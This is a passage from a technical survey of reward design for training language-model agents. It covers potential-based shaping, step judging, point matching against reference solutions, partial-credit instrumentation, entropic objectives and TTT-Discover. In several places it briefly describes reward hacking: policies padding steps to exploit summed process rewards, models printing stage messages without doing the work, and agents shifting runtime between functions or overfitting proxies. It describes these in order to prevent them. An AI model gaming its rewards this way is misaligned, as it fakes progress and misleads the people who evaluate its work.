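Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these two terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

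Suppose the four positions on Klassen's path have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has potential 0. A move forwards and a move back now earn bonuses of +3 and −3, which cancel, so the round trip still loses 2 points. The direct route gains 9 points in bonuses along the way and loses them at the goal, for a total of 97.

The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). In attempts of finite length, the potential must be zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies this result to Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward. Their rewards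 don't have the potential form, and they can change the best policy when the model specifies them wrongly.

Most methods for language models give up this guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains this by saying that the true potential is rarely known, but that affects how useful the shaping is, not whether the guarantee holds. A bigger obstacle for GRPO is that shaping that keeps the guarantee leaves the advantages unchanged. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each attempt's return, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

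When every attempt fails, the shaping doesn't push the policy in any direction on average, even if each turn is credited only with the rewards that come after it. In that case, the shaping adds −Φ(s_t) to turn t, which acts as a baseline.

Shaping does help learners that choose actions by comparing predicted values. Wiewiora (2011) proved that it produces the same updates as initializing those predictions to the potential, which steers early attempts towards promising states. A policy-gradient learner doesn't get this guidance because it samples actions from its policy. To learn from a group in which every attempt fails, it needs a reward that still differs between failures, and such a reward no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

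### Judging each step

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt instead of only the result. Fu and colleagues describe several ways to get these scores. A developer can train the model on steps that people have labelled right or wrong, or ask a general language model to judge each step. Another kind of model is trained to predict the chance of success, usually on the results of continuations sampled from the middle of an attempt.

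Judging whether a step is correct is different from measuring progress. A proof can contain true statements that don't help to prove the theorem, and in the running example, an agent can read an irrelevant file without making a mistake. A failed experiment, however, may make progress by revealing where the bottleneck is.

Adding up the step scores makes this worse. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to every valid step. A ten-step solution with the right answer earns 10 points, 9 for its steps and 1 for the answer, while an attempt with 20 valid but pointless steps earns 18. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that such summing is a primary cause of policies exploiting process rewards. It describes a remedy that scores an attempt by the lowest score among its remaining steps, so extra steps can't raise the total. This stops padding, but a short list of obvious truths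 would still score well.

Fu and colleagues tested step judging on the synthetic arithmetic problems they had used to measure the effect of length. A Gemini model judged whether each quarter of an attempt was logically consistent, and they added its scores to the final reward. The trained model solved 33% of problems of length 8, compared with 68% when trained on the final reward alone. Both methods did badly at lengths 16 and 24. On a broader set of mathematics problems, step judging did about as well as GRPO (45% against 44% on held-out problems), so the harm depends on the task. The judge was a small, cheap model, and a better one might have done less harm.

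### Matching points in a reference solution

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, rewards an attempt for reaching the intermediate results of a known solution. One of their problems asks how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. The reference solution finds that there are 4 eagles in another place, then that Beverly Forest has 4 more eagles than that, which is 8, and then that 8 is also the total. Each of these results is a point, and stating the final answer is the last one. The reward for a segment of an attempt is the number of new points it reaches:

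$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t), \qquad \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(\text{point } i \text{ reached in } s\right)$$

On its own, this would penalize original solutions. An agent that finds the right answer by its own route might reach only 2 of 10 points, while one that follows the reference solution and fails at the end reaches 9. Fu and colleagues therefore use a rule they call shortcutting, which counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it, so reaching the final answer counts as reaching all n points.

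The rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so their sum is the value of φ at the end of the attempt. This sum is n if the agent reaches the answer and less otherwise. So if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies under this reward are the same as under the final reward alone.

That some policy always succeeds is a strong assumption. Suppose no policy always succeeds on a task with 10 points. A bold policy solves the task half the time and otherwise scores 0, so it averages 5 points. A cautious policy always scores 6 points but never solves the task. Point matching ranks the cautious policy higher, while the final reward ranks the bold one higher. An agent near the limit of its ability is in this situation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which an attempt is too short to finish the task and the best policy is to maximize partial progress.

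The hard-mathematics experiments also depart from the proof. Fu and colleagues had a language model write the list of dependencies between points and instructed it not to let a final answer stand in for specific derivations, so a correct answer reached by another route may not earn full marks.

#### Less noise on long tasks

Under a final reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient falls as q^(n/2), where n is the number of necessary sub-steps and q the chance of completing each one. With point matching and separate credit for each turn, the ratio is proportional to the average number of points reached divided by the spread of that number. This gives very different results depending on how the sub-steps are connected:

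- If the sub-steps are independent, the number of points reached averages nq with a standard deviation of √(nq(1 − q)). With q = 0.9 and n = 50, the first divided by the second is 21, and it grows with √n.
- If each sub-step needs the one before it, an attempt stops collecting points at the first failure. The result is about 1 at q = 0.9, however long the task.

The corresponding figure for the final reward at n = 50 is 0.07. These figures leave out constant factors, so how they grow with n matters more than their exact values. The ratio can also be much worse than in either case. If many sub-steps depend on one hard sub-step, attempts earn either almost all the points or almost none, and in the worst case the ratio falls as 1/√n.

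Giving the whole attempt one score, equal to the share of points it reached, is worse than crediting each turn separately, because a single score makes each turn's credit vary with the luck of all the others. According to the theorem, the signal-to-noise ratio with a single score falls as 1/√n under mild conditions. But the theorem leaves out the baseline. If the learner subtracts the average score, as GRPO does, a similar calculation for independent sub-steps gives a ratio that doesn't fall with n. Turn-level credit still has a higher ratio, by a factor that grows with √n.

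#### The experiments

Fu and colleagues built two tasks that match these cases. In one, a model with 1.7 billion weights solves n separate Countdown puzzles, combining four numbers in an equation to reach a target in each. In the other, a 4-billion-weight model with 512 tokens per turn applies n operations to a matrix, such as rotations and reflections, each starting from the result of the last. On both tasks, the models learned faster with turn-level credit than with the final reward. The advantage grew exponentially with n in Countdown and more slowly on the matrix task, as the theory predicts.

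The arithmetic problems have no natural turns, so Fu and colleagues cut each attempt into four equal segments and had a Gemini model decide which points each had reached. The table gives success rates after 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Step judging | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
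| Points, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Point matching with segment scores made no difference at length 8 but helped a lot on longer problems. At length 24, either of two changes removed nearly all of the gain. Success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% when Fu and colleagues left out the final reward, and to 7.1% when they divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO originally did.

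Fu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 tries. Under the final reward, only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training, compared with about 95% under point matching. Each training attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, too few for the untrained model to solve any of the problems. When the trained models were given 16,384 tokens, GRPO solved 0.4% of the problems per try, the same as the untrained model. Point matching solved 3.5%, and POPE, a rival method that shows the model the start of a reference solution, solved 1.2%. Within eight tries, GRPO solved 2.3%, point matching 14.8% and POPE 6.3%.

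These are large relative gains from a very low start. On hard problems that the model could already sometimes solve, point matching did about as well as GRPO, scoring 46% against GRPO's 44% on held-out problems and 54% against 56% on the 2025 AIME competition.

Longer training attempts of 8,192 tokens also taught the policy to guess an answer early and stop, probably because of the pressure to finish within the limit.

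Point matching needs a reference solution for every task, a model to extract the points and a judge that reads every segment. The judge can be wrong, so Fu and colleagues gave the model attempting the task more and more of the reference solution and checked whether the judge's scores rose with its success rate. Scores from their prompt had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rate, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary grading prompt.

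### Credit for stages of a machine-learning task

An instrumented environment reports which stages of a task a program has completed. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used one to train a 3-billion-weight model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. For each task, the model writes a program that trains another model, and a grader scores the predictions. If the reward depends only on the final score, a program that crashes while loading the data gets the same reward as one that does everything right except save its output in the correct place.

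Yang, He-Yueya and Liang gave partial credit in three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements to the program, after stages such as loading the data, building a model and training it.
2. The program runs, and a script searches the output for the messages.
3. Complete failure earns −10, and each of seven possible messages adds 0.1. A valid submission earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

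The frozen copy matters because a model that wrote its own messages would very likely learn to print them without doing the work. The large penalty for failure also discourages this, since printing all seven messages gains only 0.7 points, while a valid submission gains about 10.

Partial credit improved the best solutions by an average of 22% over the same training without it. Some of that gain came from having fewer training runs that never produced a valid submission. The method needs no reference solution, but it mainly teaches an agent to write programs that work. A working program usually passes every stage, so the messages don't distinguish a good program from a better one.

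### When an agent collects points without finishing

Hu and colleagues built the most elaborate system for measuring progress. They wrote programs that generate 1,170 training tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. Each program first creates the correct data, then damages a copy and gives that to the agent. Since the correct result of every stage is known, a script can check the agent's files after each turn and compute a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. A stage can't score higher than the stages it depends on. The reward for an attempt is

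$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{task solved}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

The progress part is potential-based shaping, except that Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the potential at the end instead of setting it to zero, so that the learner can rank failed attempts. In one group of eight attempts, two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of context (the text a model can take in at once) and one built a complete database but never submitted it. All eight scored 0 on the final reward, so GRPO could not have learned from them without the progress score.

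If the reward is 1 for solving the task plus 0.25 times the fraction completed, any solved attempt earns 1.25 and any failed one at most 0.25. But when success is uncertain, this reward can still favor a policy that never solves the task. A policy that solves it 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.125 on average, while one that always gets 60% of the way earns 0.15.

To guard against gaming, Hu and colleagues accepted a task only after checking that 14 attempts to cheat all scored 0 and that the progress scorer shared no code with the final checker. The way the reward used the progress score still made a difference. They compared several versions of the reward while training a model with 9 billion weights, and tested each on computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

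| Reward, in addition to the final one | Average partial score | Solved in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.25 | 6% |
| None | 0.25 | 6% |
| Each gain in progress, when it happens | 0.29 | 11% |
| The current progress score, every turn | 0.29 | 6% |

Rewarding the current state raised the partial score as much as rewarding gains, but the model solved no more tasks than before training. When the current state is rewarded, a turn that does nothing to a nearly finished database gets the same reward as the turn that brought it to that state. Attempts grew longer, and more of them ran out of context before submitting. This change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the difference in solved tasks, because the reported rates are consistent with a test of 18 tasks, where 6% is one task and 11% is two.

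### Beyond the best known solution

The most informative of these rewards depend on a known answer. Point matching needs a reference solution, and Hu and colleagues' method needs the correct data. *ABSeeker*, a method for training web-search agents, starts from the answer to a question, works backwards to the clues that lead to it and scores each search step against them. An agent with 4 billion weights trained this way scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. When an agent tries to beat 2,000 microseconds, nobody has a faster program to take points or clues from. Hu and colleagues excluded open-ended "improve this" tasks, as well as code for graphics processors.

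A program's runtime measures partial progress without a reference. Suppose the final reward is the number of microseconds saved, or 0 if the program is slower or broken. A script can compute this value after every turn and give the agent the change since the last turn as a reward. If turn 12 saves 60 microseconds and turn 38 breaks the program, turn 12 gets a reward of 60 and turn 38 gets −60. These rewards always add up to the final reward, so the goal doesn't change. The learner should still credit each turn with all later rewards, because a rewrite often makes a program slower or breaks it before making it faster.

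Rewarding partial progress requires more measurement. *CUDA-L1* used 30 minutes per timing. At that rate, measuring all 40 turns takes 20 GPU-hours per attempt and 320 for a group of 16, compared with 8 for timing only the group's final programs. Measuring after every turn helps locate the turn that produced an improvement, but it doesn't make improvements more common. At a local optimum, small edits don't save any time, so every turn earns 0 until a larger change works.

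Readings from a profiler or from separate tests of parts of the program can reveal gains that don't show up in the total time. Suppose timing noise is about 1% of whatever is being timed. A saving of 5 microseconds is undetectable in a program that takes 2,000 microseconds, where the noise is 20, but detectable in a function that takes 200, where the noise is 2. Partial readings can also show that a failed attempt contains a useful edit, for example when it speeds up the main loop by 50 microseconds but slows data loading by 60. But an agent that is rewarded for reducing one function's time can move work into another function, so the total time has to remain the main reward.

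For tasks that train a model, the usual way to save compute is to score a proxy, such as a shorter run or a smaller model. Si and colleagues scored each nanoGPT idea after a fixed 25 minutes of training. The best program found this way also reached the target sooner, but it was still far from the human record. Agents can also overfit a proxy if they optimize it for long enough, as they did in the research loops that He, Zhang and colleagues ran.

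A developer can test a profiler reading or a proxy before using it as a reward, much as Fu and colleagues tested their judge. For example, the final times of the 77 record-setting versions of the nanoGPT speedrun are known, so a proxy that ranks those versions in the wrong order is a poor reward. A proxy that passes this test may still fail on kinds of changes that nobody has made yet.

Partial rewards can also come from the learner's own predictions. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues) uses the current value estimate as the potential, which sped up training on Atari games without any knowledge of the task. If no attempt has ever succeeded, however, this bonus disappears, and so does the credit a critic assigns.

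Partial rewards can also help indirectly, by training an agent on tasks with known answers before it works on a task whose answer is unknown. Hu and colleagues' training raised the 27-billion-weight model's success rate per try from 4% to 10% on a difficult set of command-line tasks, although none of its training tasks came from that set. The same method raised a stronger, 320-billion-weight model's success rate per try from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries stayed at 56%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mostly made this model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The smaller model solved new tasks on Agents' Last Exam, where its rate over five tries rose from 17% to 28%, which would mean five tasks instead of three if the test has 18.

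## Can training aim at the best result instead of the average?

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and rewarding partial progress only changes how each attempt is scored. But a search for a faster program needs only one exceptional attempt, however badly the others do.

Suppose one policy takes 10 microseconds off the 2,000-microsecond program in every attempt. Another saves 160 microseconds in one attempt out of 16 and nothing in the rest. Both save 10 on average, so training on the average treats them as equally good. After 16 attempts, the steady policy's best program saves 10 microseconds, while the erratic policy's best saves 103 on average. If the rare success saved 150 instead of 160, the erratic policy's average would drop to 9.4 and training on the average would favour the steady one.

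### Training only on the top attempts

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, called this mismatch the expectation problem. They trained a small neural network to write formulas that fit a set of data points, where only the best formula matters. Their risk-seeking policy gradient ranks a batch of attempts, keeps the top fraction ε and discards the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - R_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \;\middle|\; R \ge R_\varepsilon\right]$$

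R is the reward of attempt τ, and $R_\varepsilon$, the score needed to make the cut, serves as the baseline.

In tests on 12 known formulas, with 100 runs per formula and 2 million candidates per run, training aimed at the best results recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the standard gradient in an otherwise identical system. When the hidden formula was √x, the rates were 96% and 5%, even though standard training ended with the higher average reward. A third version, which imitated the best formulas found so far, reached 75.2% across all 12, so most of the gain came from concentrating on top results.

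### The entropic objective

A hard cut-off treats an attempt just below the line as worthless. The entropic objective replaces it with a smooth preference for high rewards:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

The exponential makes large rewards dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back to the scale of the reward. A larger β gives large rewards more weight. With rewards in microseconds saved, the steady policy scores 10 at any β. The erratic one scores 22 at β = 0.01 and 105 at β = 0.05, and approaches 160 as β grows.

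The gradient takes three steps:

1. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its contents divided by the contents.
2. The gradient of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ is $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)]$. This is the ordinary policy gradient with $e^{\beta R}$ in place of R.
3. Dividing one by the other gives each attempt a weight w. The weights average 1, so 1 is the natural baseline to subtract.

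$$\nabla_\theta J_\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w-1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right], \qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

When β is close to 0, $e^{\beta R}$ is about 1 + βR, so (w − 1)/β is approximately R minus its average, which is the ordinary advantage. When β is very large, the best attempt in a group of N gets a weight of about N and the others get about 0.

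The table applies this to four attempts that start from the 2,000-microsecond program. In the last column, every gain and loss is 100 times smaller, as might happen near a local optimum.

| Result (microseconds) | GRPO advantage | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01, changes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 1.02 |
| 1,990 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
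| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 2,400 | −1.70 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

As with the raw-score reward earlier, GRPO pushes hardest away from the worst attempt, while the entropic weights emphasize the fastest program.

No fixed β works throughout a search. At β = 0.1, one attempt determines the whole update while rewards still vary widely, which makes training unstable. At β = 0.01, the weights become nearly equal once the gains shrink, so w − 1 is almost zero and the policy stops learning.

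### Escaping a better-than-average habit

In the earlier example with two choices, tinkering and rewriting, the exact gradient always raised the chance of rewriting, however slightly. With three choices, it can lower that chance. Suppose a policy makes a modest improvement 70% of the time (reward 0.6), breaks the program 29% of the time (reward 0) and rewrites the algorithm 1% of the time (reward 1). The average reward is 0.43. One exact update with a step size of 1 lowers the chance of a rewrite to 0.95%, because the modest improvement also beats the average and gains probability much faster. The entropic gradient still lowers the chance of a rewrite at β = 2 but raises it slightly at β = 5.

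*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this holds in general for a single choice among several actions. The standard update can make the best action less likely, and a large enough β always makes it more likely. In a test with 100 actions, the policy started concentrated around an action worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1.0. Policies with β of 4 or more found the best action, and those with lower values stayed at 0.6. Above a certain β, however, each update helps less than it would at a smaller β. The proofs also assume an exact gradient, but in practice training estimates it from a group of attempts. If none of those attempts contains a rewrite, no value of β can reinforce one.

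### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) builds a search method, TTT-Discover, around this objective. The method keeps training a language model on its own attempts at a single problem and returns the best solution found. The policy can therefore do badly on average as long as it succeeds once.

Each run has 50 training steps. At each step, the model (gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI) makes 512 attempts in 8 groups of 64. An attempt is a single response that ends in a program and is about 16,000 tokens long on average. A run therefore makes 25,600 attempts, generates about 400 million tokens and costs about $500. To save memory, training adjusts only a small set of added weights. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the original model.

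The method resets β for every group. Dividing the weights by the group size N gives a set of proportions q, and a search finds the β at which

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n \ln(N q_n) = \ln 2$$

This is as concentrated as splitting the weight equally among half the group and giving the other half none. For the four attempts in the table, the rule gives β ≈ 0.02 and weights of 3.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If every change were 100 times smaller, β would rise to about 2 and the weights would stay the same.

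All the attempts in a group start from one earlier solution, which the method picks by the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Q(s) is the best reward earned by any attempt that started from solution s, or the reward of s itself if there have been no attempts. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher, n(s) counts how often the search has built on s or its descendants, and T is the total number of such expansions. The constant c, which scales with the range of rewards, sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore also returns to solutions it has rarely built on. Reusing solutions also lengthens the effective horizon, since a program can pass through many responses before it is finished.

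### Results against people, sampling and evolution

The paper reports every problem attempted. In the first three tasks below, all from mathematics, a program builds a function that proves a numerical bound. TriMul and MLA-Decode are graphics-processor code from GPUMode community competitions, and the AtCoder tasks are programming contests. The last task removes measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells. OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search, and the best-of-25,600 baseline used the same model and number of attempts without training. A dash means the paper gives no result.

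| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | OpenEvolve | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
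| MLA-Decode, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | – | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39, points (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | – | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, million points (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | – | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Cell-data denoising, score (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The clearest win is on TriMul, where the new code took 15% less time than the best human entry on an H100 processor and less than half the time on an A100, although training included no A100 timings. GPUMode's organizers judged the code's strategy similar to that of the best human solutions but better executed.

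Several other margins are small. The lead in AtCoder contest 39 is 65 points out of 567,000, and the search behind it started from another AI system's fifth-place program. On denoising, OpenEvolve came within 0.01 of the leading score, even though its long prompts caused many of its responses to be cut off. On the Erdős problem, sampling alone beat the earlier record and accounts for over a third of the total improvement over that record.

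TTT-Discover brought no gain on three tasks. Its bound for the second autocorrelation inequality was weaker than one found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. On circle packing, which involves fitting circles with the largest total radius into a square, it only matched the best known results. On MLA-Decode, it never beat the top human entry by a statistically significant margin. During training, TTT-Discover timed its MLA-Decode programs on a different type of processor from the competition's, and a different one of its programs was fastest on each of three test machines.

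### How much comes from the objective

The paper also removed parts of the method and reran TriMul, using its own timer instead of the competition's.

| Training | Starting point | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
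| Entropic, fixed β of 2 | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Earlier solutions, simpler selection rule | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions produced most of the speed-up. It made the best program 2.6 times as fast without any training, while entropic training without reuse saved only 78 microseconds. Adding the entropic objective to reuse gave a further 1.7-fold speed-up, enough to beat the best human time. Training on the average reward added only 4%. This fits the Stanford experiment by Si and colleagues, where average reward rose but the best result did not.

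With a fixed β, the improvements faded late in training, as expected from the weights in the earlier table. But these are single runs on one problem, and according to the paper, more tuning might have helped the weaker versions. The simpler selection rule did well partly because of a lucky early program.

### Conditions and costs

The method needs a graded reward, because no value of β helps when every attempt in a group scores 0. Inverse runtime is one such reward, since it still ranks attempts that fall short. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* names sparse and binary rewards as the most important direction for future work.

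Adaptive β also amplifies timing noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. If all 64 programs in a group are equally fast and the timer's errors follow a normal distribution, the program with the luckiest timing gets about eight times the average weight, by a rough calculation. The noise also affects the archive, where a program with a lucky timing is favoured as a starting point until it is timed again.

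Petersen and colleagues found that their top-fraction gradient kept recovering one test formula when they added heavy noise to the reward. Imitating the best formulas found so far became much less reliable, probably because a lucky score is never removed once it is stored. But in formula search, a correct formula scores far above a wrong one, whereas two well-tuned programs may differ by less than the timer's error.

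Focusing on top results can also narrow the search. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, sorted TTT-Discover's valid solutions to four mathematical problems by the kind of algorithm they used. By the last of six training steps, one kind made up 82–93% of them. The entropy of the mix averaged 0.65 bits, about the same as an 83–17 split between two kinds. These were single runs of a model with 8 billion parameters and 64 attempts per step. Training may not be the only cause, since repeatedly starting from the same leading solutions may also narrow the ideas. To counter the narrowing, they add an uncertainty bonus, which is another method for leaving a local optimum.

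The $500 pays for a policy tuned to one problem, so each new problem needs another run. The figure also assumes that each attempt is a single response. With attempts of 80,000 tokens, like those of the 40-turn agent, the same number of attempts would need five times as many tokens. Timing 25,600 programs for 30 minutes each, as *CUDA-L1* did, would take 12,800 GPU-hours. The objective also doesn't help assign credit within an attempt, because every token in a response gets the same weight.

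### Comparisons later in 2026

Other groups have since tested whether the training is worth the resources it uses. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept TTT-Discover's reuse of solutions and compared leaving the model unchanged, training it, and leaving it unchanged but having it maintain a written memory of coding lessons and successful ideas.

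| Task | Model weights | Reuse only | Reuse and training | Reuse and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | 8 billion | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| Erdős | 120 billion | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 8 billion | 1.50524 | 1.50525 | 1.50433 |
| First autocorrelation | 120 billion | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 8 billion | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | 0.9492 |
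| Second autocorrelation | 120 billion | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |

Training helped the larger model on all three tasks but did not help the smaller one on the first autocorrelation inequality. Memory did better than training in every row. With the 8-billion-weight model, it also took 83–85% less computation and about half the running time, not counting the time to evaluate programs. Combining memory and training gave worse results than memory alone on both tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it.

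The gaps between memory and training are small, though, and the training results come from the original paper. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran TTT-Discover three times per task as a control for a curiosity bonus. On the Erdős problem, the reruns with the 8-billion-weight model averaged 0.380995, while the original run reached 0.380932. That difference is about 12 times the gap between training and memory in the first row, so the ranking in that row could easily be due to chance.

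In the reruns, the method beat best-of-25,600 sampling on all six mathematical tasks, with models of both 8 and 14 billion weights. But with the smaller model on one of the two denoising data sets, it scored 0.647, behind three evolutionary searches with unchanged models (0.679 to 0.712) and a rival training method (0.721). With the 14-billion-weight model, it scored 0.701 and beat all four.

Other programs have beaten TTT-Discover's TriMul record. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) timed several published programs on an H100 under the same software. TTT-Discover's program took 1,262 microseconds, compared with the 1,161 it took on the competition's own system. K-Search's program, produced using commercial models without training them, took 1,131. The best entry on the public leaderboard took 1,128.

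Their own method reached 1,129 microseconds. It trained only a small model, again with the entropic objective, to suggest changes in plain language, and a much larger, unchanged model wrote the code. When the small model had 8 billion weights, this training cut the best time from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds and raised the score on a task of packing irregular shapes from 84.9 to 91.9. When they trained the small model to write whole programs itself, it reached only 9,665 microseconds and a score of 41.6.

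This division of labour also costs less. On the packing task, a run with gpt-oss-120b writing the code cost about $120 and scored 83.2, while TTT-Discover cost $283 and scored 83.7. The reward goes to a short suggestion instead of thousands of tokens of code, but a faulty implementation can still make a good suggestion score badly, as in the Stanford experiment.

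## What helps a search leave a local optimum?

Favouring the best attempts helps only if some attempt reaches a better solution. A search that always builds on its fastest program may never find one, because the changes needed to reach it can make the program slower at first. The known remedies are to keep slower programs as starting points, reward unfamiliar solutions, or make several changes before evaluating any of those changes.

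### Two edits that only work together

Suppose two edits would together speed up the 2,000-microsecond program. The first packs its numbers into a compact format, and the second replaces the main loop with one that reads several packed numbers at a time. With only the first edit, the old loop has to unpack every number, and the program takes 2,150 microseconds. With only the second, the program has to pack the numbers before the new loop can start, and it takes 2,100 microseconds. With both edits, it takes 1,600.

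Suppose also that 1,000 edits are possible at any point and that each, made alone, slows the program. A greedy search tests and rejects them all, so it stays at 2,000.

A search that makes two random edits at a time can escape the local optimum, but only one of the 499,500 possible pairs works, so it needs about half a million tries on average. Long jumps on rugged landscapes also take many tries. Ten random edits at once include the right pair about once in 11,000 tries, but if the other eight each slow the program by 50 microseconds, they cancel the pair's 400-microsecond gain.

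An archive lets a search restart from slower programs. Suppose it sorts programs into 50 kinds by number format and loop type, keeps the fastest of each kind, and starts each try from one of the 50 at random. Once the archive holds both one-edit programs, each try has a 2/50 × 1/1,000 chance of completing the pair, so the search needs about 25,000 more tries. That is one-twentieth as many as with random pairs, even though 98% of the tries start from a program slower than the best one.

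The saving depends on discarding most programs. An archive that kept all 1,000 one-edit variants would again need about half a million tries. The 50 kinds must also distinguish between number formats, because otherwise the packed program would compete with faster programs of the same kind and be discarded.

A language model doesn't choose edits at random, so it may propose packing together with the new loop that makes packing useful. If it does this in one attempt out of a hundred, the search needs about a hundred attempts. A 40-turn attempt is long enough for both edits, but an agent that times the program after each edit and undoes whatever slows it down is doing a greedy search and loses the benefit of proposing the edits together.

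### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attributed poor exploration to two failures. A learner may forget how to reach a promising place, or its random actions may stop it from getting back there. If 5% of its actions are random, for example, it repeats a 100-step route without deviating only 0.6% of the time.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouped into cells of similar ones. On Atari video games, a cell is a shrunken, greyscale picture of the screen. The algorithm repeats four steps:

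1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Restore the saved state of the game at that cell.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the exploration keeps a direction.
4. Add any new cells, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

A policy then learns by imitation to follow the best routes in a randomized version of the game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, this policy averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On *Pitfall* it averaged 6,954, where earlier methods had scored nothing.

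Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that receives a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO received no reward in a billion frames. A method that gives a bonus for rarely visited cells also received no reward, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded 99% of the time.

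Go-Explore's performance depends heavily on how its cells are defined. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined them by room, position and keys held, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to 1.7 million. Like branching from the middle of an attempt, Go-Explore requires restoring a saved state, which is easy when the environment is a program. A version that instead trains a policy to return to each cell averaged about 98,000 on the same game.

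### Archives of programs

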